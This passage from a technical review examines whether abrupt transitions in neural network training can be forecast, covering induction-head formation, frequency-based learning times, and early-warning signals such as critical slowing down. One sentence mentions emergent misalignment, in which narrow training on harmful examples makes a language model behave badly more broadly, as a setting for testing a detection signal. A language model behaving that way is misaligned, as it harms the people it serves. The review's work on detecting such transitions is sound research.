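Studies of artificial copying tasks appear to contradict the formula, because in these tasks longer contexts delay induction heads. Zucchet and colleagues, whose escape-time formula for a single attention layer also grows with sequence length, tested this on associative recall. The model sees a list of key-value pairs and then one of the keys, as in "X 4 Z 9 Q 2 Z", and must answer with the matching value, 9. They measured how long a two-layer transformer took to reach 5% accuracy and fitted

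plateau length = 0.55 · (vocabulary size)^0.79 · (number of pairs)^2.25.

Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau about 4.8 times as long, and doubling the vocabulary makes it 1.7 times as long. The fit accounts for 98% of the variation, though this was again measured on the same runs used to produce the fit.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for a simplified two-layer transformer. It proves that if the weights start at zero and all inputs have a certain symmetry, training can change the model in only 19 ways, however large it is. In the paper's experiments, three of these were enough to form an induction head, one for each step of the mechanism described above. If only these three can change and the query always refers to the last pair, the formation time grows in proportion to the square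 of the number of pairs. Like the information-exponent results, the proof doesn't give the constant of proportionality.

The square comes from two signals that are each weakened by a factor of about N. Before training, attention is spread over all N pairs, so the right label makes up only about 1/N of what reaches the output. The first layer's signal about which item came before each label is also about N times weaker. The gradient that teaches the second layer where to attend depends on the product of these signals, so it is proportional to 1/N².

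The language-model results differ because lengthening the context has other effects there. In associative recall, each sequence contains one question regardless of length, so more pairs add wrong places to attend to without adding anything else to learn from. In language modelling, the model predicts the next token at every position, so doubling the context also doubles the number of predictions in each step. Longer passages of real text also contain more repetition. In the web text used by Aoyama and colleagues, going from 64 to 1,024 tokens raises the frequency from 0.17 to 0.46 and the reliability from 0.07 to 0.14.

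The formula itself suggests that the extra predictions are not the whole explanation. Doubling the context and halving the batch leaves the number of tokens per step unchanged, but the formula still gives 16% fewer steps. Extra repetition is a plausible reason. Zucchet and colleagues found that letting the queried key appear several times in the context made formation up to four times faster. (With too much repetition, their models learned to pick the most frequent value and failed on sequences without repeats.)

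Batch size has no role in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues because they use the exact average gradient over all possible sequences, which has no noise for a larger batch to reduce. Their result isolates the difficulty of finding the right token, while the language-model formula also reflects two benefits of longer contexts.

If those benefits run out, the difficulty should eventually dominate. Aoyama and colleagues saw possible signs of this in runs with a batch of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, where the longest contexts no longer brought formation earlier and may have delayed it, but they stress that they have not confirmed the cause. The small gain from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens and the late formation in Olsson and colleagues' models fit this explanation but do not test it. A direct test would add irrelevant text to each passage while keeping the number of scored predictions and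 useful repeats the same.

### Parts that wait for one another

An induction head might be easier to forecast if its parts formed in a known order. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examined this with a two-layer transformer that saw two handwritten characters, each with a label, and then had to label a copy of one of them. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to read them from the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels present. Its accuracy stayed at 50%, then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

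The researchers then trained the model again while supplying some parts of the mechanism in perfect form from the first step. This shows which of the remaining parts cause the delay.

| Parts supplied | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token step | Sharper transition, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying to the output | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 steps |
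| Previous-token step and matching | Smooth improvement with no plateau |
| Previous-token step and copying | Nearly smooth improvement |

The network learns each part of the induction circuit quickly when the others already work. Training plateaus because each part is almost useless without the others, as are the weights multiplied together in the simplest solvable networks. Copying contributed to the delay as much as the other parts did, though it had received little attention because researchers assumed it was easy.

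This also explains why different changes to the data delay formation. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the number of character classes slowed only the learning of matching, while increasing the number of labels slowed only the learning of copying. They suggest training the parts separately, which is much faster, to predict how a change in the data will shift the full transition, but they did not test such a forecast on new runs. They also warn that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

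The order in which an induction head's parts develop is a poor guide to when it will form. In Zucchet and colleagues' transformers, both attention layers learned at the same time. Muşat and colleagues proved that in their simplified model copying comes first, then matching, and the previous-token step last. In that model, a previous-token head appears only as the induction head is completed, too late to serve as an early sign. Matching can begin before then because even an untrained first layer passes on a faint trace of the previous token.

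The previous-token step nevertheless contributes to the delay in language models. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention heads so that each could mix information from the previous token into its comparison, which largely builds this step into the model. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

Extra attention heads can also make induction heads form sooner. Singh and colleagues trained their model with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, and repeated this for each head. Every version learned the task later than the full model, and how much later depended on which head was active. The smallest language model behind Aoyama and colleagues' formula had eight heads in each layer, so their finding that model size makes no difference may not hold for models with fewer heads.

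## Does the frequency of a skill in the training data predict when it is learned?

Frequency predicts learning times well in artificial data where every skill is equally hard, at least when training uses plain gradient descent. Language models also tend to learn common facts and words before rare ones. But in the most direct test of timing, a forecast based on frequency was too early by a factor of about three. Frequency also poorly predicts when a model will learn any particular fact.

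In the simplest account, halving a skill's frequency doubles the number of training steps needed to learn it. Each step follows the average gradient over a batch, so examples that make up 1% of the batch get 1% of the weight in that average. If the skill appears half as often, each step teaches it half as much, so the network needs twice as many steps but trains on the same number of relevant examples. This holds only if skills don't affect one another and each needs a fixed amount of signal.

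### Skills with known frequencies

Nobody knows exactly how often ordinary text calls for a given skill, so Michaud, Liu and colleagues designed a task in which the experimenter sets the frequencies (*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, 2023). In this task, called multitask sparse parity, each input is a string of control bits followed by a string of task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which task bits matter. For instance, if control bit 2 is on, the network might have to output whether the number of ones in task bits 2 and 7 is odd or even. Each control bit stands for a separate skill, and every skill depends on the same number of task bits.

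Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 such skills, each with three relevant bits out of 100. The loss on each skill stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent skills. The average loss across skills fell smoothly because the drops came at different times.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, calculated when the drops should come. They gave each skill its own pair of weights, a and b, as in the simplest solvable network. The product R = ab measures how well the model has learned the skill, and training has to raise it from a small starting value R₀ to a target S. Only a fraction p of the examples involve the skill, so the earlier equation applies with the learning rate η multiplied by p:

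dR/dt = 2ηp · R(S − R).

The solution is an S-shaped curve:

R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) · e^(−2ηpSt)).

The skill is half learned when the term containing the exponential equals 1, which happens at

t = ln(S/R₀ − 1) / (2ηpS).

If all skills start from the same R₀, only p differs between them, and the time a skill takes to reach its midpoint is inversely proportional to its frequency. The same is true of any other threshold, so rarer skills also take longer to rise from a low threshold to a high one.

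In the main test, the frequency of skill k was proportional to k^−1.6. Learning times should then be proportional to k^1.6, which gives relative times of 1, 3.0, 5.8, 9.2 and 13.1 for the first five skills. If the network half learns the most common skill at step 1,000, it should half learn the fifth at about step 13,100.

A real network learns more slowly than this model because it first has to learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues assumed that this slows every skill by the same factor. They measured the factor, 22, on a network trained on a single skill and used it without further fitting to predict the learning curves of a two-layer network trained on five skills. Performance on each skill began to rise at about the predicted time but took longer to level off, because each skill depended on many hidden units that learned at different speeds. The forecast is therefore more accurate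 if a skill counts as learned at a low level of performance than at a high one. Nam and colleagues compared the curves by eye and give no average error.

In another experiment, a transformer learned five skills, with the frequency of the kth skill proportional to k^−1.9. Onset was defined as the time when a skill reached 5% of full strength. Across five seeds, onset times scaled as k^1.9, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long as the first. This confirms the predicted ratios between skills, but a forecaster would still have to measure one skill's onset to convert those ratios into training steps.

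### All at once or one after another

Michaud and colleagues' quantization model treats a network's abilities as a long list of indivisible pieces, called quanta, that the network either has or lacks. The model assumes that the time to learn each quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the frequencies follow a power law, the average loss then also falls as a power law.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found a case where this assumption fails. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, they trained a two-layer network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long. Rapid progress on it began only once the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

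With Adam, a network can learn a rare task quickly after it has learned a common one, because Adam's steps stay large even when the gradient is small. Sign gradient descent is an extreme version of Adam that moves every weight up or down by the same amount, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose the common task pushes a weight up with strength 1 and the rare task pushes it down with strength 0.1. The total is 0.9 upwards, so the weight moves up one full step, as it would without the rare task. After the network has learned the common task, only the downward push of 0.1 remains, and the weight moves down one full step. Plain gradient descent would move it only a tenth as far.

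In a simplified model with two skills, the time to learn the rare skill under plain gradient descent was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency in the training data. Under sign descent, it levelled off at twice the common skill's learning time, however rare the skill was. With Adam, the learning time fell between these two results.

*Physics of Skill Learning* describes the competition with an equation. If u is the part of a skill that the network has not yet learned, then for skill i

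du_i/dt = −η · p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N₀),

where the sum runs over all skills, η is an effective learning rate and N₀ stands for wasted effort. As the network masters the common skills, the sum shrinks and the rare skills speed up. If nothing is wasted and each skill is far more common than the next, the network learns the skills strictly one at a time, each in the same number of steps. This limiting case is the domino model.

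The frequencies in the five-skill test are not that unequal, but the equation can still be solved for them, with N₀ set to zero. The table compares the result with independent learning. It shows the time taken to half learn each skill, relative to skill 1.

| Skill | Share of examples | Independent learning | Competing skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 5.8 | 3.0 |
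| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 13.1 | 4.1 |

Independent learning and competition both predict that common skills come first, but they predict different spacing between skills. Nam and colleagues trained their two-layer network with plain gradient descent, and its skills followed the wider spacing. Removing a common skill from the data while keeping a rare one at the same frequency would also distinguish the two accounts. The rare skill's onset would come sooner if skills compete and stay the same if they are learned independently.

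The independent and domino models also predict different rates of decline in the overall loss. For skill frequencies proportional to k^−1.6, ten times as many steps should cut the remaining loss to 42% of its value if skills are independent, but to 25% in the domino model. *Physics of Skill Learning* tested such predictions on 500 parity skills with several settings of Adam and several frequency distributions. With the settings that trained best, the loss tended to fall at a rate between the two predictions.

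Even for one optimizer, the answer depends on whether skills share weights. An experiment in the same paper used a loss with four parts, each counting one-tenth as much as the one before. When each part depended on its own weight, sign descent reduced all four at the same pace, so importance had no effect on timing. When every part depended on all four weights, sign descent reduced them one after another. A forecaster would therefore need to know how much skills share weights, as well as how common they are, to predict when a network trained with Adam will learn them.

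### Skills too rare to learn

A formula based on 1/p predicts a learning time for every skill, including skills that the network will never learn. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, prove this for a simple network with room for only N features. The best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength in that task. A feature of strength 3 in a task that makes up 0.5% of the data therefore has higher utility than a feature of strength 1 in a task that makes up 1%. In their simulations, training up to ten times longer did not make the network learn the features it had left out.

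The spacing of examples also matters. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for many steps at a time (1,280 in one experiment) and then supplied a concentrated batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks made some progress on each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more of their progress and built on it. The researchers also inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were rare and complex.

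Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested the link between frequency and timing directly. They invented 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed their biographies into web text. All the biographies had the same form, so they were nearly equally hard to learn. They varied the share of biographies in the mixture from 80% to 20% and trained a model with 70 million weights on each mixture.

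When biographies made up more than about 40% of the data, the number of steps needed to memorize them grew in proportion to 1/share, as the simple argument predicts. Below that share, the number of steps grew much faster. Gu and colleagues fitted formulas to the runs with shares of 30% or more and used them to predict when the model would reach 40% accuracy at lower shares. At a share of 25%, the model took more than 2.9 times as long as a power law predicted and more than twice as long as an exponential predicted. At 20%, the reported error of more than 1.9 times is a lower bound, because accuracy was still near zero when the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

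Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. Storing biographies uses capacity that could otherwise improve predictions of web text, and when biographies make up less than some critical share of the training data, using that capacity for web text reduces loss more. They found that this critical share follows a power law in model size. A forecaster could therefore estimate whether a model of a given size will memorize the biographies at all, but close to the critical share, a small error in the estimate would greatly change the predicted onset.

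### Facts in ordinary text

Researchers usually measure a fact's frequency in real training data by counting how often its subject and answer appear together, such as "France" and "Paris". In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these counts with recall at checkpoints of OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, for 1,197 facts in 12 languages. By step 400,000, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. The correlation was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000 but already strong at step 30,000.

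That correlation describes groups of facts. To predict recall of individual facts, the researchers chose a frequency threshold for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it. Accuracy ranged from 60% for Spanish to 84% for Greek, even though they chose the thresholds using the same facts they scored. The 82% accuracy for English was only slightly better than they would have gotten by predicting that the model would recall every fact, since it recalled about 80% of them. They also predicted only what the model could recall at one checkpoint, not when it first became able to recall each fact.

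There may be no fixed number of exposures at which a model learns a fact. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on Wikipedia and fitted the chance of picking the right answer after x appearances of a fact:

chance = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α.

A higher α means that the model learns more from each appearance. Their best model, a 360-million-weight version of Llama, had an α of 0.120. The formula then gives 12% for a fact that never appears, 34% after 10 appearances, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. The rise is very gradual, with no threshold. The formula's estimates are too low for common facts: the same model correctly answered 85% of those that appeared at least 1,024 times.

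Christoph and colleagues write that the moment of learning is hard to define because a model can infer a fact from related facts and can lose a fact it once recalled. *LMEnt* (2025) measured learning and forgetting over intervals of 20,000 training steps. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval and learned 8% of those that appeared only 1 to 10 times. Because an onset requires performance to stay above a threshold, forgetting can delay it for a long time, even for a common fact.

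The number of exposures needed also varies widely between experiments. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models trained on natural text rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. Training with less precise four-bit numbers raised the number needed. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) looked instead for an internal sign of learning, a single linear rule that maps one representation to another, such as each country's to its capital's. This rule appeared consistently once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The timing of these occurrences during training made no difference, which supports the idea of a fixed amount of signal. But the amount differs between models, so a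 forecaster would have to measure it again for each one.

### Words and tokens

A model's knowledge of a word also accumulates steadily. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, describes word learning as a process in which each exposure to a word adds to the learner's knowledge until the word is learned. Children need far fewer exposures for words they learn later, as if each exposure taught them more. In small language models trained on 24 million words of speech addressed to children, the amount learned per exposure stayed about the same. The number of exposures needed still varies from word to word and can't be determined from the word's frequency.

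How well a word's frequency predicts when a language model learns it depends on how researchers measure learning. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) compares several measures of whether a model has learned a word. Log frequency by itself was a weak predictor of when learning happened under some of these measures, but under the others it was consistently the best of the predictors tested, which also included word length and concreteness.

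Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in context while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the midpoint as the time the token was learned. On average, the model learned common tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens in general prose earlier than those in code. It also tended to learn tokens earlier when it could predict them from a short stretch of preceding text. These averages cover large groups of tokens, and Wang and colleagues do not report the error in predicting a single token's learning time from its frequency.

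### What a count leaves out

A model can learn equally common skills at different times because some are much harder than others. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic problems of lengths 1 to 10, all equally common in the training data. It learned them from shortest to longest over 400,000 steps, and the longest were still much harder for it at the end. Frequency alone would have predicted that it would start learning all ten lengths at the same time. A forecaster could try to correct for difficulty, but would need to measure it without first watching another model learn the same skill.

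It is also unclear which training examples count toward a skill's frequency. A person might treat two-digit addition as one skill, while a network might learn carrying separately and use it for subtraction too. When Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of just one. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, in which case no single frequency determines when the loss falls. The same problem arises with facts that appear in several languages. The best threshold for Catalan was 2,506 documents, yet OLMo-7B recalled 384 of the 1,197 facts in Catalan even though those 384 fell below the threshold. Many of them were common in English, and what the model learned there carried over, so a forecast based only on Catalan documents would have been too late.

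A common skill can be learned late if it depends on a rare one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested for this kind of dependence with 53 simple tasks and 38 composites built from them, such as turning "write" into "WRITING", which requires forming the word and then capitalizing it. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where a model exceeded a fixed accuracy, and used models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite was learned no earlier than either of its parts. It was learned before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. A model can therefore sometimes do a composite task before it passes the tests for both parts, perhaps because it solves the composite in another way or because the separate tests are harder than they look.

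The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, even though many had trained on different data. An earlier model's order may therefore be a more practical guide than counting examples, though it doesn't predict the step at which each skill will appear. The orders were considerably less similar when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

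The same study reconstructed the learning curves of composite tasks from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, and 19 to 32 points when the researchers used only simple tasks. But they computed each representation from prompts that the model had answered correctly, which a forecaster could not do for a skill that the model still lacked.

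## Do the warning signs used for tipping points in nature work on training runs?

There is little evidence so far that these warning signs work on training runs. Ecologists and climate scientists check whether a system is taking longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, which can mean that its current state is about to become unstable. But many training plateaus begin near a state that was never stable, so there is no loss of stability to detect. The best-developed version of the method for neural networks produced a signal in four kinds of transition, but all four were already known, and it is unclear how much warning the signal gives or how often it is a false alarm.

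### Slower recovery before a tipping point

A one-line model is enough to explain the idea:

x(next) = a·x + noise.

Here x is a system's distance from its resting state, such as the difference between a fish population and its usual size. At each step the system keeps a fraction a of that distance, and random noise pushes it up or down. Half of any disturbance disappears in one step if a is 0.5, but in 69 steps if a is 0.99. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down.

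Slow recovery affects measurements in two ways. Successive values become more alike (the correlation between them equals a), and x varies more widely because old disturbances persist when new ones arrive. If the variance of x has settled at V, the next step produces a²V plus the variance of the noise. That sum must again equal V, so

V = noise variance / (1 − a²).

| a | Variance of x ÷ noise variance | Steps to lose half of a disturbance |
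|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 693 |

When a reaches 1, the system stops returning to its resting state. Someone who doesn't know the system's equations can therefore suspect that a is approaching 1 if both the variance and the correlation rise.

Slowing down is a useful warning sign when nobody can simulate the system well enough. Clarke et al. (2026) write that climate tipping points are extremely difficult to predict by running a model forward from present conditions, so forecasters often look for slowing down in observations instead. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, lists other abrupt changes that researchers would like to predict, including the spread of deserts, asthma attacks and financial crises.

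However, a single record can easily be misleading. In the one-line model, estimating the variance from 1,000 measurements gives a standard error of about 14% when a is 0.9, but about 45% when a is 0.99, because at 0.99 each value mostly repeats the one before. The estimate is therefore least precise close to the tipping point. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that statistics such as variance can be unreliable even under ideal conditions. It recommends estimating the number of missed transitions and false alarms for each possible alarm threshold.

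Researchers who study only records that end in a transition will also overestimate how well warning signs work. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that tipped purely by chance and found that common warning statistics gave more false positives in them. Such a system has to wander far from its resting state before it tips, and this can look like a warning.

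The method makes four assumptions:

- The system is in a stable state, so it returns after a small disturbance.
- Some condition that affects this state changes slowly compared with the system's recovery.
- The random disturbances are small and stay about the same size.
- The state loses its stability gradually, so a rises smoothly towards 1.

### Tipping without slowing down

A system can also tip while its resting state is still stable. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this happens in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances carry the system into a different state. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up with its moving resting state, although the same change made more slowly would not have tipped it. Neither requires a to approach 1. Only bifurcation-induced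 tipping, in which the resting state loses stability, has to produce slowing down. False alarms are also possible, because some systems slow down without tipping, as Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) note in *Early warning signals*.

Fast change can make the warning too short even when the state does lose stability. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long tube of flowing air. When they raised the power very slowly, the air began to oscillate violently at about 600 watts. When they raised it quickly, the oscillation began at a power up to 470 watts higher, because the air stayed near its quiet state for a while after that state became unstable. The correlation between successive pressure readings rose well before the oscillation, but faster heating shortened the warning. The variance rose only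 around when the oscillation started.

Variance and correlation can even fall before a transition. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. As the population's territory shrank, its usual size got closer to the critical size, but it also returned to its usual size more strongly after each disturbance. Variance and correlation both dropped by more than half, which would normally suggest growing stability, but all 5,000 simulated populations collapsed. If slowing down and speeding up occur together, they can cancel out and leave no warning.

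Machine learning may detect subtler patterns than variance and correlation do. Sevinchan and colleagues trained a model on simulated tipping systems, and it detected transitions earlier and more accurately than those two measures in 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology. The model can also use up to three earlier records of the same system, so a developer could in principle give it records of finished training runs. But *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) warns that deep-learning detectors still produce false positives, especially on systems unlike those they were trained on.

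### Is a plateau a stable state?

The one-line model describes training well when a network is near the bottom of a valley in the loss. Let w be a weight's distance from the bottom and h the curvature of the valley. The gradient is h·w, so with learning rate η, each step multiplies w by a = 1 − ηh and adds noise from the random choice of batch. If the valley slowly flattens, h approaches zero, a approaches 1, and the weight should show critical slowing down.

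Many plateaus are not valleys, though. The two-weight network whose escape time can be calculated exactly starts with both weights near zero. This is close to a saddle, a point that is stable in some directions and unstable in others. The sum of the weights grows by a factor of 1 + ηs at each step, where s is the target for their product. With s = 1 and a learning rate η of 0.001, a is 1.001 from the first step. Because the state is unstable from the start, a forecaster who waits for a to approach 1 will get no warning.

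Small differences still grow during such a plateau. An observer could mistake this growth for slowing down, but the two cases need different calculations. If the sum of the weights is 1% of the size at which the loss visibly falls, then at this growth rate it needs another ln(100)/0.001, or about 4,600 steps, to reach that size. This estimate requires measuring how fast the sum is growing; a rise in variance alone isn't enough to predict when the loss will fall.

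Changes in the learning rate can also mislead a forecaster. Gradient noise enters the weights multiplied by η, so in the valley the variance of w is roughly proportional to η divided by the batch size. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) treats this ratio as the temperature of training, because it sets the strength of the random motion. Suppose ηh is 0.1 and the developer cuts the learning rate to a tenth of its value. Then a rises from 0.9 to 0.99, as it would before a tipping point, while the variance falls about tenfold, even though the valley has not changed. Developers commonly lower the learning rate during a run, so a forecaster who watches only the correlation could get a false alarm.

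Slowing down is most plausible where a network has settled into one solution and something slowly makes that solution unstable. Continued training on gradually shifting data could do this. Weight decay could also do it before grokking, by slowly shrinking the weights, but grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm to destabilize the memorized solution. Truong and colleagues' networks still grokked with the norm held fixed. Slowing down isn't expected before an escape from a saddle, a chance jump between two stable solutions, or a transition that follows a sudden change in the data or learning rate.

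### A direct test on a loss of robustness

One direct test of the classical signs involves training runs in which a network suddenly loses an ability. In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has slightly altered to fool it. Single-step attacks reduce the computation this takes, but partway through training the network may lose its resistance to stronger, multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports a run in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

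With one measurement per epoch, rising variance and correlation gave a warning in only 3 of 11 runs that collapsed. In two runs, Pan then measured much more often the cosine between the directions of the weak and strong attacks, which is 1 when they alter an image in the same way. Over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, its variance rose 150- to 280-fold in both runs, and the correlation between successive values rose from about 0.7 to 0.88.

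Sparse measurements can easily miss slowing down. If a is 0.99 per training step, the correlation between values 1,000 steps apart is only 0.00004, so checkpoints saved that far apart could not reveal the slowing.

Pan identifies the pattern in the two runs as critical slowing down, but the numbers don't fit the simple model. If the noise had stayed the same, an increase in correlation from 0.7 to 0.88 should have roughly doubled the variance. The variance rose far more than that, so nearly all of the rise must have another cause, such as stronger noise or the steady fall of the cosine from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. A falling average raises both variance and correlation unless the analyst subtracts it first. Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in directions that barely affect the training loss, so that nothing pushes them back, but in that case a would be close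 to 1 all along.

The fall in the cosine may still be a useful warning, because it began before the collapse, which took only about 75 batches. But both closely measured runs collapsed, so they can't show how often the cosine falls in runs that don't collapse.

### Losses that move together

In 2026, Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proposed a signal designed for neural networks. A new ability should affect many examples in a related way. As the network begins to explore the change in its weights that produces the ability, the losses on those examples should start to rise and fall together, perhaps before the network can perform the task. The method looks for this in four steps:

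1. Choose a fixed set of examples, called the probe set.
2. At regular intervals during training, record the loss on each example.
3. Over a sliding window of recent measurements, compute how strongly each pair of losses varies together. This gives a covariance matrix, which Hennick and Corlouer call the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix.
4. Find the matrix's eigenvalues. Each one is the strength of a pattern in which the losses vary together.

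The spectral heat capacity is the variance of these eigenvalues, and it is large when a few patterns dominate. The participation ratio is roughly the number of patterns that contribute:

participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues).

Suppose the probe set has four examples, and the loss on each has a variance of 1.

| How the losses vary | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
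|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| In two pairs | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All together | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each loss varies by the same amount in all three cases, so separate loss curves would not show the difference. The method also takes little compute, because it only requires running the network on the probe set. The eigenvectors of the matrix show which examples vary together, and this may help a researcher interpret the change. But the probe set has to include examples that the new ability affects.

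Hennick and Corlouer prove that the spectral heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down. In a second-order transition, the valley around the current state gradually flattens in one direction, so fluctuations in that direction grow and one eigenvalue separates from the rest. The proof does not cover first-order transitions, in which the system moves to a different valley and the current one may not flatten at all.

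Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks, the formation of induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a language model behave badly more generally. They report that the spectral heat capacity worked as an early signal in all four settings, essentially without tuning. This is encouraging because the settings differ so much. But they already knew when each transition happened when they looked for a rise in the signal, so they did not have to decide in advance what would count as an alarm.

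Hennick and Corlouer treat the transition in deep linear networks as first-order, so critical slowing down can't explain the result there. In their account, the network turns towards a useful direction in its weights, and the losses begin to vary together before growth along that direction lowers them much. The signal would then detect the early part of learning itself. This could still be useful, but the proof doesn't show that such a signal will appear in other first-order transitions.

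Gradual learning could also trigger the signal. Suppose the losses on 100 examples each fall steadily by 0.1 over a long window, while also varying independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The shared fall makes one eigenvalue about nine times as large as the others, although no transition is near. The average loss would also show this fall clearly, because averaging over 100 examples cuts the noise's standard deviation to 0.01. The matrix therefore adds the most information when some losses rise as others fall, and a fair test would compare its warnings with those from the average loss.

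The spectral heat capacity also depends on the overall amount of noise. Doubling the variance of every loss doubles every eigenvalue and quadruples the spectral heat capacity, but leaves the participation ratio unchanged. A higher learning rate could therefore cause a false alarm unless the researcher first divides the matrix by its total variance.

Howe says that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times, false-alarm rate or comparison with a simple baseline. The false-alarm rate matters because Xu's commutator defect rose even in networks that never grokked. Howe also tried an internal signal based on eigenvalues that needed no labelled examples. It looked promising at first but failed when Howe tried to confirm the result.

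### An instability at step 37

*Feature Lottery* (Yang, 2026) gives a different account of how concepts emerge, in which the network's representations become ready to separate into groups long before its performance improves. Yang fits clusters to the network's internal representations using a probe that does not affect training. The clusters all have the same width, and their centres start at the same point. The precision β is 1 divided by the square of the width.

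Whether the centres separate depends on how widely the representations are spread. Let λ be their variance in the direction where they vary most. The curvature of the probe's loss when two centres move apart in that direction is proportional to

β(1 − βλ).

While this is positive, the centres return to the same point. It becomes negative when β exceeds the critical value 1/λ. If λ is 4, for example, the critical precision is 0.25, which corresponds to a cluster width of 2. The centres therefore start to separate when the cluster width falls below the standard deviation of the representations. During training, the representations spread out and the probe's clusters narrow, so β can exceed its critical value.

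Yang tested this on small transformers that learned clock arithmetic, with three seeds for each setting.

| Setting | Mean step at which the ratio passes 1 | Mean step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 97 hours, weight decay 1 | 37 | 8,900 |
| 113 hours, weight decay 1 | 39 | 6,633 |
| 97 hours, weight decay 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 |
| 97 hours, weight decay 1, trained on 50% of pairs | 54 | 1,250 |
| 97 hours, no weight decay | 36 | none by step 50,000 |

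The other networks trained on 30% of the pairs. The ratio passed 1 within 60 steps in every run, including the three that never grokked, so passing 1 can't predict whether a network will grok. It is no better at predicting when, because the networks that grokked first were the last to pass 1. The ratio later rose highest in the networks without weight decay, so a high value doesn't mean that grokking is near.

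Yang interprets the plateau as a slow escape from a state that became unstable around step 37. If this is right, any critical slowing down would have to occur in those first few dozen steps, not in the thousands of steps before grokking. But the calculation shows only that the arrangement of the probe's centres becomes unstable, not that the network's own weights are near a saddle. In another of Yang's tests, the ratio was already above 1 in an image network with random weights, so it can exceed 1 without any learning.

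Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict roughly when a network will grok. Since the ratio looks much the same in every run early on, nearly all of the information must come from the weight decay. For six weight decays between 0.1 and 1, Yang fitted

grokking time ∝ (weight decay)^−1.23,

which is close to the exponent of −1.26 in one of Truong and colleagues' studies. The average error is about 9%, though the formula is 26% too early at a weight decay of 0.2, and Yang fitted it to the same runs. The runs without weight decay may also have stopped too soon, since even networks with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps to grok.

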